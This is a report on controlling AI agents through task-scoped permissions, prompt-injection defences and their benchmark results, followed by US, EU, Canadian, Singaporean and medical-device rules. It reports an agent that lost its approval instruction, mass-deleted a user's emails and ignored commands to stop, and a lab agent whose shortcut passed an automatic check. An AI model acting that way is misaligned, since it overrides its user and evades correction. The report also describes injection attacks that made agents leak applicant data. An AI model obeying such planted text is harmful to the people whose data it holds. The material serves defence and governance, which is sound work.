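The fifth step is a *run-time policy check*, in which software checks each action as the agent attempts it. This software never reads the invoice, so a note at the foot of the page can't affect the check. The note might still trick the agent into approving $4,200 instead of $4,150, but the money would go to Harlow.

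*AGENTCAP* (2026), a design for controlling agents as they run, sets exact rules for narrowing permissions when an agent starts a helper. Each permission covers one action on one resource. The invoice agent would therefore hold separate permissions for reading the contract and for marking the payment, and would pass only the first to a helper that reads the contract. The helper's copy can't allow more uses than the original (b′ ≤ b) or expire later (e′ ≤ e), and it must allow fewer handovers (d′ < d). If the agent's permission allows two handovers, the helper's allows at most one, and a helper started by that helper can't pass the permission on at all.

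The checkpoint also has to count all the payments against the permission that the clerk's request created, because comparing each copy with its original isn't enough. An agent allowed one payment could give ten helpers permission for one payment each, and every copy would still pass that comparison.

### Where the idea comes from

Most computer systems keep a list of who may use each file or database and check each request against it. In *capability-based security*, which dates from the 1960s, a program instead holds an unforgeable token for each thing it may use, much as a person holds a key. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) proposes such tokens for agents. Each token would record the agent's identity, who granted the access, its purpose and any limits on it. Either a person or another agent with its own token could grant access.

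Capabilities offer a solution to the confused deputy problem, which is how the warehouse supervisor was able to learn from the invoice agent what the lawyers had charged. Tallam (2026) explains in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that a confused deputy mixes up its authority to act with the choice of what to act on. With capabilities, the supervisor would have had to give the agent a key to the payment records, and the supervisor didn't have one.

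Tallam extends this to chains of people and agents. An agent at the end of a chain may do only what every member of the chain may do. If the clerk can approve up to $5,000 and the agent up to $4,200, a helper at the end of the chain that can only read still can't approve anything.

Drift got its access to customers' data through OAuth, a standard that normally grants broad categories of access, such as reading a calendar. A 2023 extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets an app ask for something much narrower. One example in the extension is a payment of €123.50 to a named merchant's account. European banks have had to tie a customer's approval of an online payment to its amount and payee for several years.

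*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposed extending OAuth to agents. The user would sign a *delegation token* that identifies the user and the agent, sets limits and has an expiry date. A website receiving the token could then check whom the agent was acting for and what that person had allowed.

However, South and colleagues would not use the task as the foundation for permission. They distinguish limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report", from limits on resources, such as read-only access to one folder. Software can enforce the folder rule exactly, but nobody can easily list every operation that drafting a report might involve, which is a good reason not to rely on a task description as the limit. The Harlow permission mostly avoids this problem because the task determines when the permission starts and ends, and a payment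 system can check its limits.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) is an untested proposal from Google DeepMind researchers. It would let agents keep standing permissions for routine work that is easy to undo. For high-stakes work, an agent would get access only for as long as the task lasted, sometimes after a person had approved it. An agent that delegates part of a job would have to pass on a strict subset of its own access, using Delegation Capability Tokens. If the agent started behaving suspiciously, the system would cancel every token along the chain. The researchers accept that for small, low-risk tasks the burden of these precautions can outweigh the task's value. Listing overdue invoices may be one such task, provided that the agent's standing permission is read-only.

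### What the prototypes achieved in tests

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a simulated office with email, banking, travel and chat tools. It contains 97 ordinary tasks, and the attacks are instructions hidden in the material the agent reads. A good defence stops the attacks and still lets the agent finish its tasks.

Progent, a system built by Shi and colleagues, checks an agent's tool calls against a list of permitted actions. An AI model drafts the list from the user's request, and conventional software enforces it. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. The to-do list turns out to require reading recent mail and posting a summary to Slack, so the model proposes adding those actions. A logic program then checks whether each proposed change would widen the agent's permissions.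 Progent applies narrower rules automatically, but somebody has to approve wider ones. A hidden instruction might trick the model into proposing to let the agent forward the inbox to a stranger, but somebody would still have to approve the change.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, is stricter. As Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, it splits the work between two models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out, which is rather like writing a new fixed workflow for every request. The second reads emails and other untrusted text but can't use any tools. CaMeL tracks where each piece of data came from as the program runs, and can refuse to send anything to an address taken from an untrusted email. Text in an invoice could still lead the second model to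 report the wrong price, but it couldn't add a step to the program.

Since then, researchers have found gaps in CaMeL and proposed repairs. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) describe a program that first records a customer as rich and corrects the record only if the balance is low. If the balance is high, the program changes nothing, so CaMeL doesn't mark the record as secret and the program can email it to an outsider. They built an agent called Randori on a system that tracks such data correctly, as they showed with computer-checked proofs.

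Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that several agents could be unsafe together even when CaMeL protected each one. They asked a group of agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, and hid an instruction in the applicant database. The first two agents treated the database's contents as untrusted. But the coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted, so it also followed the hidden instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately.

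*SecureClaw* (2026) tested its design against adapted versions of Progent and CaMeL. *Bounded Agents* (2026) limits what agents can delegate to one another, and *aiAuthZ* (2026) uses a gateway with a strict list of approved payees.

| System and who tested it | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Progent, by Shi and colleagues | 1.0%, down from 39.9% | About as many completed as without it |
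| CaMeL, by *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 completed |
| Progent, by *SecureClaw* | 20 more than SecureClaw allowed | 59 of 97 completed, the same as SecureClaw |
| Randori, by Garby and colleagues | 2 of 1,296 (banking only) | About as many as CaMeL without its policy checks |
| Multi-CaMeL, by Peters-Gill and colleagues | 0.0%, down from 12.9% | About 25 percentage points fewer on a separate benchmark |
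| Delegation limits, by *Bounded Agents* | None observed | Within two points of Progent while under attack |
| Payee list, by *aiAuthZ* | 0 of 20, the same as without it | 80% completed, down from 100% |

The security gains are large, but estimates of how many fewer tasks agents complete vary widely. CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, against 84% for an undefended system, a far smaller loss than in SecureClaw's comparison. SecureClaw is a rival system, and its developers had to adapt CaMeL to run the test, so their figure may overstate the loss. But Garby and colleagues also found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed.

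Part of the performance loss comes from planning in advance. CaMeL's first model has to write a program for handling data it hasn't seen, so it struggles when the next step depends on what an email contains. The loss is smaller with better models. Multi-CaMeL lost about 14 points with the two strongest models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, compared with 25 on average. The loss is larger on harder tasks. *AgentDyn* (2026) used tasks in which agents must adapt as they go, and agents running GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, completed far fewer of them with any of the defences tested than with none.

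Without added defences, the newest models also resist many of AgentDojo's attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 in the multi-agent test. This makes the benchmark less useful for comparing defences, but it doesn't mean the model is safe. Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a larger exercise in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every frontier model. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, a fraudster who sends 100 different invoices has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). A limit that the model can't override is therefore worth having even when the model resists most attacks.

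A limit such as the payee list can also block legitimate work. Both models in that test already resisted the attack. The gateway blocked seven tool calls that served the attacker, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. The percentages are rough because there were only 20 cases per condition, but any accounts department that takes on new suppliers would soon have the same problem.

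Everything in the table is a research system tested on simulated work. Progent may be the easiest to adopt, because Shi and colleagues connected it to widely used tools for building agents. However, it can't check an agent's built-in tools if it runs only as an outside relay. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) moves enforcement to the operating system's core, so that even an attacker in full control of the agent can use only the functions its task needs. The parts companies already use are more basic: expiring tokens, access packages with end dates, single-use cards and payment approvals. Google's AP2 payment protocol comes closer to the Harlow permission, because a user can sign a *mandate* that authorizes an agent to spend up to a set amount. According to Tomašev and colleagues, AP2 has no way to check that the agent did the work properly.

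### Can people approve each action?

A simpler alternative is to have the agent ask the clerk before it does anything important. This works well for an agent that changes two records a week. But the invoice agent handles 200 invoices a day. If each one needed four approvals, the clerk would spend three hours and 20 minutes a day answering 800 requests, at 15 seconds each. The clerk would either stop using the agent or approve requests without reading them.

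Research on phones suggests that many people would stop reading the requests. In a 2012 study of Android users by Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues, only 17% paid attention to the permissions an app requested when they installed it, and only 3% of survey respondents could answer three questions about what the permissions meant. An accounts clerk approving payments would probably take more care than someone installing a game, but would also see far more requests. NIST's warning about consent fatigue applies here too, and CaMeL's developers list user fatigue among its limitations.

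Reading every request may not be enough either. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists had an agent compare how fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then for the group. Instead it used one fly to represent them all, and by chance the answer was close enough to pass the automatic check. The scientists found the mistake only when they reviewed how the agent had done the work.

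Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene usefully only if they understand the agent, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. Companies often supply a pause button or an approval prompt without meeting all three conditions. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Nobody could review that much text for every invoice. The fieldwork doesn't measure how often people click without reading, because the laboratory's scientists mostly examined finished work rather than approving actions one by one, but it does explain why even a careful person might approve the wrong thing.

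Task-scoped permission can reduce the number of requests and make each one easier to judge. The clerk could approve a whole job with its limits, which would take 50 minutes a day instead of 200. "Pay Harlow up to $4,200 for order 318" is much easier to assess than "Allow the agent to use the payment tool?" Progent reduces the work further by requiring approval only for changes that would widen permissions, which made up 6% of the changes its model proposed. No attack succeeded when people reviewed the initial rules and these wider ones. But they were taking part in a security test, and a clerk at the end of a long day may be less alert.

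### Requests without clear limits

The Harlow payment suits this approach because the order already contains the payee and the amount. Many requests are vaguer. If the clerk writes "sort out the overdue invoices", the software can't determine whether to list them, pay them or dispute them with the suppliers. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, argues that a person has given the agent a licence rather than a task if they can't specify the expected outcome.

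Asking people to specify everything would defeat the purpose of using an agent. The laboratory's scientists debated how much of their method to put in the agent's instructions. The agent had to make its own assumptions if they included too little, but if they included too much, they had already done the thinking for it. An accounts clerk who had to write a page of limits for each request would probably find it quicker to do the work by hand.

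The most practical reply is to issue permission in stages. For "sort out the overdue invoices", the agent could first get read-only access and list the invoices with a proposed action for each. The clerk would then approve particular payments, and the software would issue a permission for each one.

Staging also protects against an agent that loses track of its instructions. Huang describes a researcher at Meta who told an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for approval. The agent lost that instruction from its memory and began deleting messages in bulk, ignoring her commands to stop. With read-only permission, it could not have deleted them even after losing the instruction.

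### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

An agent can also stay within every limit and still do something nobody wanted. Huang imagines a record of 47 approvals that doesn't show what they lead to. Suppose a dishonest supplier splits a $58,800 bill into 12 invoices of $4,900 to stay under a $5,000 limit. A checkpoint that checks each payment separately would approve all 12.

The checkpoint therefore has to take earlier actions into account. The $50,000 daily cap on agents' combined approvals would stop the payments after the tenth invoice. In another example, from Tallam, an agent that has read confidential material can't send anything outside the company for the rest of the session, even if sending would otherwise be allowed. The permissions in *AGENTCAP* can likewise forbid combinations of actions.

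These rules catch only the combinations somebody anticipated, and only if every step is visible at the checkpoint. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a malicious person could divide a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces and give them to different agents. A limit in the payment system would still catch excessive payments, because every payment goes through it. But no single system could detect that three agents had together assembled a list of employees' home addresses.

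### Mistakes in setting the limits

A person or program has to turn the request into limits, and may get them wrong, for instance by taking the figures from a source that an outsider controls. If the software had copied the maximum amount and the bank account from Harlow's invoice instead of the company's own records, a fraudster could have set both by sending a false invoice, and the checkpoint would have enforced them.

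When a request is vague, an AI model usually has to draft the limits. South and colleagues give the example of a user who wants an agent to work on one project's files but stay out of the financial folders. The model lists the project's folders, excludes one called "financials2023", and shows the result to the user for approval. A hurried user might not notice that the project's budget is in a folder with a different name.

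Progent's results suggest that models draft limits fairly well. Fewer than 5% of attacks succeeded, whichever of the tested models wrote the limits. On a second benchmark, 3.9% succeeded, mostly because the names and descriptions of the attacker's tools closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told the tools apart without knowing which to trust. They also concede that users may approve wider permissions by mistake. When the amounts are large, a company should take the limits from its own records where it can and use a model only for the rest.

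### Agents that start without a request

The invoice agent normally starts when an email arrives, so nobody is there to request a payment or approve its limits. *SentinelAgent* (2026), a design for US federal agencies, requires every chain of delegated permissions to begin with a human user. The supplier who sent the email can't be that user, because an outsider would then be granting access to the company's payment system.

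A company can solve this with a reusable *task template* that a manager approves once. The accounts template might read: "When an invoice matches an open order, allow one payment, up to the amount of the order, to the supplier's account on file, within 24 hours." Each email would then produce a new permission with its own limits. The chain begins with the manager who approved the template, and the email determines only which order the software looks up. Invoices that don't match an order, including many from new suppliers, go to the clerk.

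A template is a standing approval, so it brings back some of the original problem. But it is much narrower than permission for the agent to approve any invoice up to $5,000. A fraudster who faked an invoice for a real order could at most make the company pay its real supplier for something it had ordered, perhaps before delivery. This protection depends on the supplier's bank account on file being correct, so the treasury agent that updates suppliers' bank details should not run from a template, and a person should confirm each change with the supplier by phone.

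Templates take time to write, and somebody has to revise them when the company changes how it buys things. They are worth the trouble for a job that happens 200 times a day, but not for one that happens twice a year, because the clerk can approve those limits in person. A template with an end date, like an access package, would at least stop working if everyone forgot about it.

Tying permission to the task would help less with the recruiter's agent from earlier. Even if a template limited the agent to one vacancy's applications and one spreadsheet until Friday, the agent would still give low scores to parents who had taken time off. But the recruiter would have to request a template for ranking job applicants, and whoever approves templates could refuse.

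## To what do laws and official rules attach duties?

Official rules may limit the choices of whoever approves the recruiter's template. Several governments have rules that cover AI for screening job applicants. These generally depend on what the AI is for, regardless of which product the recruiter built it in. They differ on who has to act, and some don't apply yet.

US federal agencies authorize systems, through an authorization to operate (ATO), but they count AI by *use case*, the specific purpose for which an agency uses it. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists 23 general fields that a use case entry may need, including one about an ATO. The duties come from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum that OMB issued in April 2025 and numbered M-25-21. In a footnote, Vought (2025) explains that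 accepting the risk of a use case is separate from authorizing a system. An agency can therefore have a valid ATO for its office suite and still break the rules with an agent that somebody built there.

### When is a federal use of AI high-impact?

Under M-25-21, AI is *high-impact* if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include a person's civil rights, access to a job or a loan, health and safety, and critical infrastructure. A use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision.

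The memorandum also lists 15 categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact when AI is a principal basis for what the agency does. One covers federal employment, including hiring and the screening of applicants. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories isn't high-impact has to notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing. The clerk's invoice agent probably wouldn't be high-impact, even though it could lose the agency far more money than the recruiter's agent, because the test mainly concerns rights and safety.

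Before putting AI to a high-impact use, the agency must test it under realistic conditions and complete an impact assessment. The assessment covers the AI's purpose, the quality of the data and the likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the AI has to review it, and a named person then signs to accept the risk. Once the AI is in use, the agency must monitor it, train the people who operate it, provide suitable human oversight and collect feedback. People affected by a decision should be able to get a timely human review and, when appropriate, appeal.

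Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to do all this or stop using the AI. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, and the same officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations. Vought also treats a significant change of purpose as a significant modification, and agencies' reassessment plans have to cover such modifications. If a recruiter uses an agent to check whether applications are complete and then starts using it to rank them, the first assessment is no longer enough.

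A test on past applications would probably have exposed the bias in the recruiter's agent.

### What the federal inventory leaves out

Agencies must report their AI use cases to OMB every year, but they don't have to list every instance. OMB calls individual reporting of all AI in off-the-shelf products "impracticable" and lets agencies report 20 common uses collectively, including summarizing meetings, drafting documents and searching for agency information. If 400 employees build agents to summarize meetings, the agency can report them all once. It must still list each high-impact use individually.

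This is a sensible way to keep saved prompts out of the inventory, but an agent with a common purpose can still do harm. The list includes sorting help desk tickets, which was the job of the ServiceNow agent that a researcher tricked into enlisting a more powerful one. A collective entry for ticket sorting wouldn't show what else such an agent could reach.

The 2025 inventory contained 3,611 individual use cases from 56 agencies, 445 of them high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. Microsoft's Copilot tools supported 102 of the use cases. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) attributes about the same total to only 41 agencies, perhaps because some of the 56 had no individual use cases to list.

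Reports of how fast the total grew also differ, because they start from different figures for 2024. The list the White House first released in December 2024 had 1,757 uses from 37 agencies, FedScoop reported. OMB kept adding late submissions, and by 23 January 2025 its *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* had 2,133 uses from 41 agencies. The increase is 106% from the first figure and 69% from the second, which is the better baseline because it is more complete.

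Even 69% overstates the growth in actual use. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, which its spokeswoman attributed to changes in reporting, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, the total rose from 2,115 to 3,186, or about 51%.

The Defense Department doesn't have to submit an inventory, so none of the agents on GenAI.mil appear in these figures. In five weeks, its users built about 28 times as many agents as the number of use cases the rest of the government reported for the year, though one use case may cover many agents. The department does have to follow the rules on high-impact uses, except for AI in national security systems. If a civilian personnel office there built an agent to rank applicants, the office would have to do the same tests and assessments as an office at any other agency, but OMB couldn't find the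 agent by reading an inventory.

Brookings found that even among agencies that do report, more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required details about how the agency managed the risk. The agencies may have done this work, but outsiders can't tell.

The phrase "principal basis" also lets agencies avoid the duties attached to high-impact uses. In 110 cases, an agency decided that a use OMB presumes to be high-impact was not. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings report, called the "principal basis" test "extremely narrow" and told FedScoop that many agencies gave it as their reason. The previous administration's test was whether AI controlled or significantly influenced an outcome. After the change, agencies downgraded 32 of the uses that Wirtschafter could match between the two years, including nine for law enforcement. Another 175 kept their status,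 so agencies mostly didn't use the new wording to avoid the duties.

Suppose a federal recruiter has the agent rank 200 applications and reads only the top 15. This use should count as high-impact, because the ranking was the only basis for the decision on the other 185. The recruiter could reasonably say that the ranking only informed the choice among the top 15, since a person read those applications and picked the winner.

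### The EU's test of intended purpose

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems rather than use cases, but it classifies most of them by purpose. A system is *high-risk* if it is one of certain regulated products that need an outside safety assessment, or a safety component of one. It is also high-risk if its purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example.

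The Act places most of its duties on the *provider*, generally the organisation that develops a system or has it developed. The organisation that uses the system is the *deployer*. A system's *intended purpose* is the use the provider intends, as described in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. This definition works well for a company that sells CV-sorting software, because the company knows what its product does and has to describe it to sell it. It works less well for the maker of an office suite, whose customers can use the product to build things the maker never thought of.

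The high-risk rules for recruitment don't apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. They now start on 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products start in August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. By October the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

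Other parts of the Act already apply:

- **Banned practices:** Eight bans have applied since February 2025, including one on emotion recognition in workplaces. An agent that judged applicants' moods from video interviews would probably break it.
- **General-purpose models:** Companies that supply the models behind agents have had duties since August 2025.
- **Transparency:** Most of the remaining rules took effect in August 2026. Under the Commission's guidelines, agents designed to interact with people must disclose that they are AI, according to the law firm Covington. The recruiter's agent would need to do this if it wrote to applicants, but not if it only ranked them.

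Older laws also protect job applicants. Discrimination law applies whether or not an employer uses AI, and EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A court might well apply the same reasoning to a ranking that eliminates 185 people.

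### Who answers for the recruiter's agent?

Suppose that in 2028 a company in France has approved an office suite that includes a general agent builder. A recruiter there spends ten minutes using it to make an agent that ranks applicants.

The agent is almost certainly high-risk. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that do only narrow or preparatory work, and the Commission's draft guidelines put CV parsers and interview schedulers in this group, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). The same guidelines list ranking tools and software that scores applicants' answers as high-risk. The exemption also doesn't apply to systems that profile people, and ranking applicants by their work history would normally involve profiling. Promising that a person will make the final choice doesn't change the classification.

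#### Article 25: who is the provider?

Article 25 lists three ways another organisation can take on a provider's duties. Two of them, set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25 Responsibilities Along the AI Value Chain*, are putting its own name on a system that is already high-risk and substantially modifying such a system. The third is changing the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, explicitly including a general-purpose system, so that it becomes high-risk.

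The third seems to fit the recruiter's agent, but only if the agent builder wasn't already high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), that depends on how the vendor describes the builder. If the vendor presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. Forbidding recruitment in the terms of service isn't enough if the vendor's examples or marketing promote it.

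There are three plausible answers to who the provider is:

1. **The employer, by changing the purpose.** The vendor has clearly excluded recruitment in all its materials. The recruiter used the builder for recruitment anyway, so the employer becomes the provider under Article 25.
2. **The vendor.** It advertised the builder for every kind of office work, perhaps with a hiring agent among its templates. The builder was therefore high-risk from the start, and the employer is only a deployer unless it has substantially modified the system.
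3. **The employer, by making a new system.** The recruiter has in effect developed an AI system that the employer puts into service for its own use. That makes the employer a provider under the Act's ordinary definition, without any need for Article 25.

Data Protection Report lists creating an agent to sift CVs as a way to become a provider, separately from using a general tool for a high-risk purpose. This supports the third answer, though the first would leave the employer in much the same position. The second answer is the most awkward for vendors, who would have to assess their builders for purposes their customers choose. Vendors will probably write clearer exclusions to avoid this, so the employer will probably be the provider in most cases.

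The Commission's guidelines are a draft, and even the final version won't bind the courts. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, where it will need to specify whether an agent is a new system or a new use of an existing one.

#### What the employer and the vendor owe

As the provider, the employer would need to manage the agent's risks throughout its development, write detailed technical documentation, assess whether the agent meets the Act's requirements and declare that it does. It would also have to apply the CE mark, the label used on products such as toys and medical devices, and register the agent in an EU database. The employer should do all of this before the agent is first used, so a recruiter who built the agent and used it the same day would put the employer in breach.

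The vendor's duties depend on which answer is right. If the employer has changed the purpose, the original provider loses its provider duties for that system but must cooperate and supply necessary information, according to the European Commission's *Article 25*. Under the Act as passed in 2024, however, a vendor that clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one doesn't have to hand over the documentation. An employer could therefore take on the heaviest duties when the vendor owes it the least help.

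If the agent is a new system, the vendor supplies one of its parts, and the 2024 text requires the vendor and the provider to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Few companies will have negotiated such an agreement with the maker of their office suite just for one recruiter.

#### Article 26: the deployer's duties

The employer also uses the agent, so it has a deployer's duties under Article 26 whoever the provider is. It must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the agent, and make sure any input data it controls is relevant and representative. It must also monitor the agent, keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them.

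If the vendor is the provider, the employer has the vendor's instructions to follow. Otherwise the employer has to write its own, and in this case the only instructions are a few sentences that the recruiter typed into a form.

The recruiter is unlikely to owe these duties personally, because the Act treats the organisation with authority over the system's use as the deployer. This is less clear if the employer had forbidden such agents and the recruiter built one anyway. The employer would argue that it never put the agent into service. A regulator could answer that the employer hired from the shortlist, and would probably have the better argument if managers knew where the shortlist came from. Data Protection Report advises employers to adopt a policy and, ideally, technical controls to avoid becoming providers by accident. Keeping agents out of the applications folder would be one such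 control.

An agent that an employer builds early may still come under the rules later. The European Commission describes an exemption for high-risk systems in service before a cut-off date, originally 2 August 2026, but the exemption ends if the system's design changes significantly. A maker who keeps improving an agent could end the exemption without realising it.

### Canada, Singapore and medical devices

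The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* advises federal departments to start with a narrow, well-defined use case and name a person accountable for the agent. They should limit the agent's data and tools, give it its own ID, and reassess the risks if its tools, data sources, permissions or scope change. Departments must also check whether the agent falls under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which requires them to complete and publish an impact assessment for systems that make or help make administrative decisions.

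The guide also says that when the person accountable for an agent leaves a role, the department should pause, reassign or switch off the agent unless somebody else explicitly takes it over. This would have covered the accounts clerk's move to sales, but only if a manager had known that the clerk had an agent.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to choose suitable uses for agents, limit each agent's access and autonomy in advance, and decide when a person must approve its actions. It also recommends technical controls and user training. The framework divides responsibility among the companies that develop models, supply agents and deploy them, which suits products such as Copilot Studio. It is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no rule unless another law applies.

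Medical-device law is older and much stricter. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must usually clear or approve a new device that carries more than a low risk, and its decision covers a stated use. Software cleared to detect strokes on brain scans can't be sold for finding tumours without a new decision. Since late 2022, the FDA has also been able to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and how the changes could affect safety. It might plan to retrain the stroke software on images from new scanners and release the update only if the software still detects at least 95% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans. The manufacturer can then make that change without going back to the FDA, but it can't use the plan to add tumour detection.

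This is like approving a range of agents, except that the approval also specifies a purpose. For example, an employer could approve an agent to check that applications are complete, and agree in advance that the recruiter may add job types if the agent passes the same tests. Using the agent to rank applicants would need a new decision.

| Rules | What they regulate | Who must notice that a duty has arisen | How the authority would find out |
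|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-21 | A use case | Officials in the agency | The yearly inventory, except for Defense and the intelligence agencies |
| EU AI Act | A system with an intended purpose | The provider, who may be the employer; the deployer for its own duties | Registration, inspections and complaints |
| Canada's guide | An agent with a defined use | The agent's accountable owner and the department | Mainly through published impact assessments and audits |
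| Singapore's framework | An agent in a particular use | The organisation deploying it | It has no reporting duty |
| US medical-device law | A device for a stated use, with any agreed changes | The manufacturer | An application before sale, then inspections and injury reports |

The FDA learns of a new device much more reliably than the other authorities would learn of an agent, because a manufacturer has to apply before selling a device openly. But the FDA reviews the manufacturer's stated use, and doctors can generally use the device for something else. An employer whose staff make their own agents has a larger version of this problem, since there may be no sale, label or application.

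### Who knows what the agent is for?

Rules based on purpose work only if someone who knows about the agent also knows that its purpose matters. The recruiter who knows that the agent ranks applicants may never have heard of Annex III, and the company's lawyers, who know Annex III, don't know the agent exists. The vendor stores the agent's instructions, but its contracts may stop it from reading them, and it has little reason to look for duties it might have.

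The authorities depend on what these people report. OMB can check an entry in an inventory, and a European regulator can inspect a registered system, but neither can tell from its list that an unreported use is missing. Rejected applicants could complain, and a few complaints might be enough to start an investigation. However, an applicant who receives a standard rejection email has no way of knowing that software made the ranking unless the employer discloses it, which the employer can't do if it doesn't know about the agent.

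The rules also discourage employers from looking for agents like the recruiter's, because they may find dozens, each of which needs documentation and tests. An employer that doesn't look has no paperwork until something goes wrong. Ignorance isn't a defence under the AI Act, and regulators setting a fine must consider whether the breach was negligent. That should persuade a careful company to look, but it will have less effect on one that doesn't expect anyone to check.

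An accurate agent registry would help, but the company could also start from the decisions that the law regulates. A company with 5,000 agents might fill only 300 vacancies a year. For each one, the personnel department could ask the recruiter how the shortlist was made and whether any software scored or sorted the applicants. This takes a minute per vacancy and could uncover a ranking agent that was missing from the registry or registered as a filing assistant. A recruiter could still lie, but the lie would have to be about a particular decision, and the company might find evidence of it in the platform's logs.
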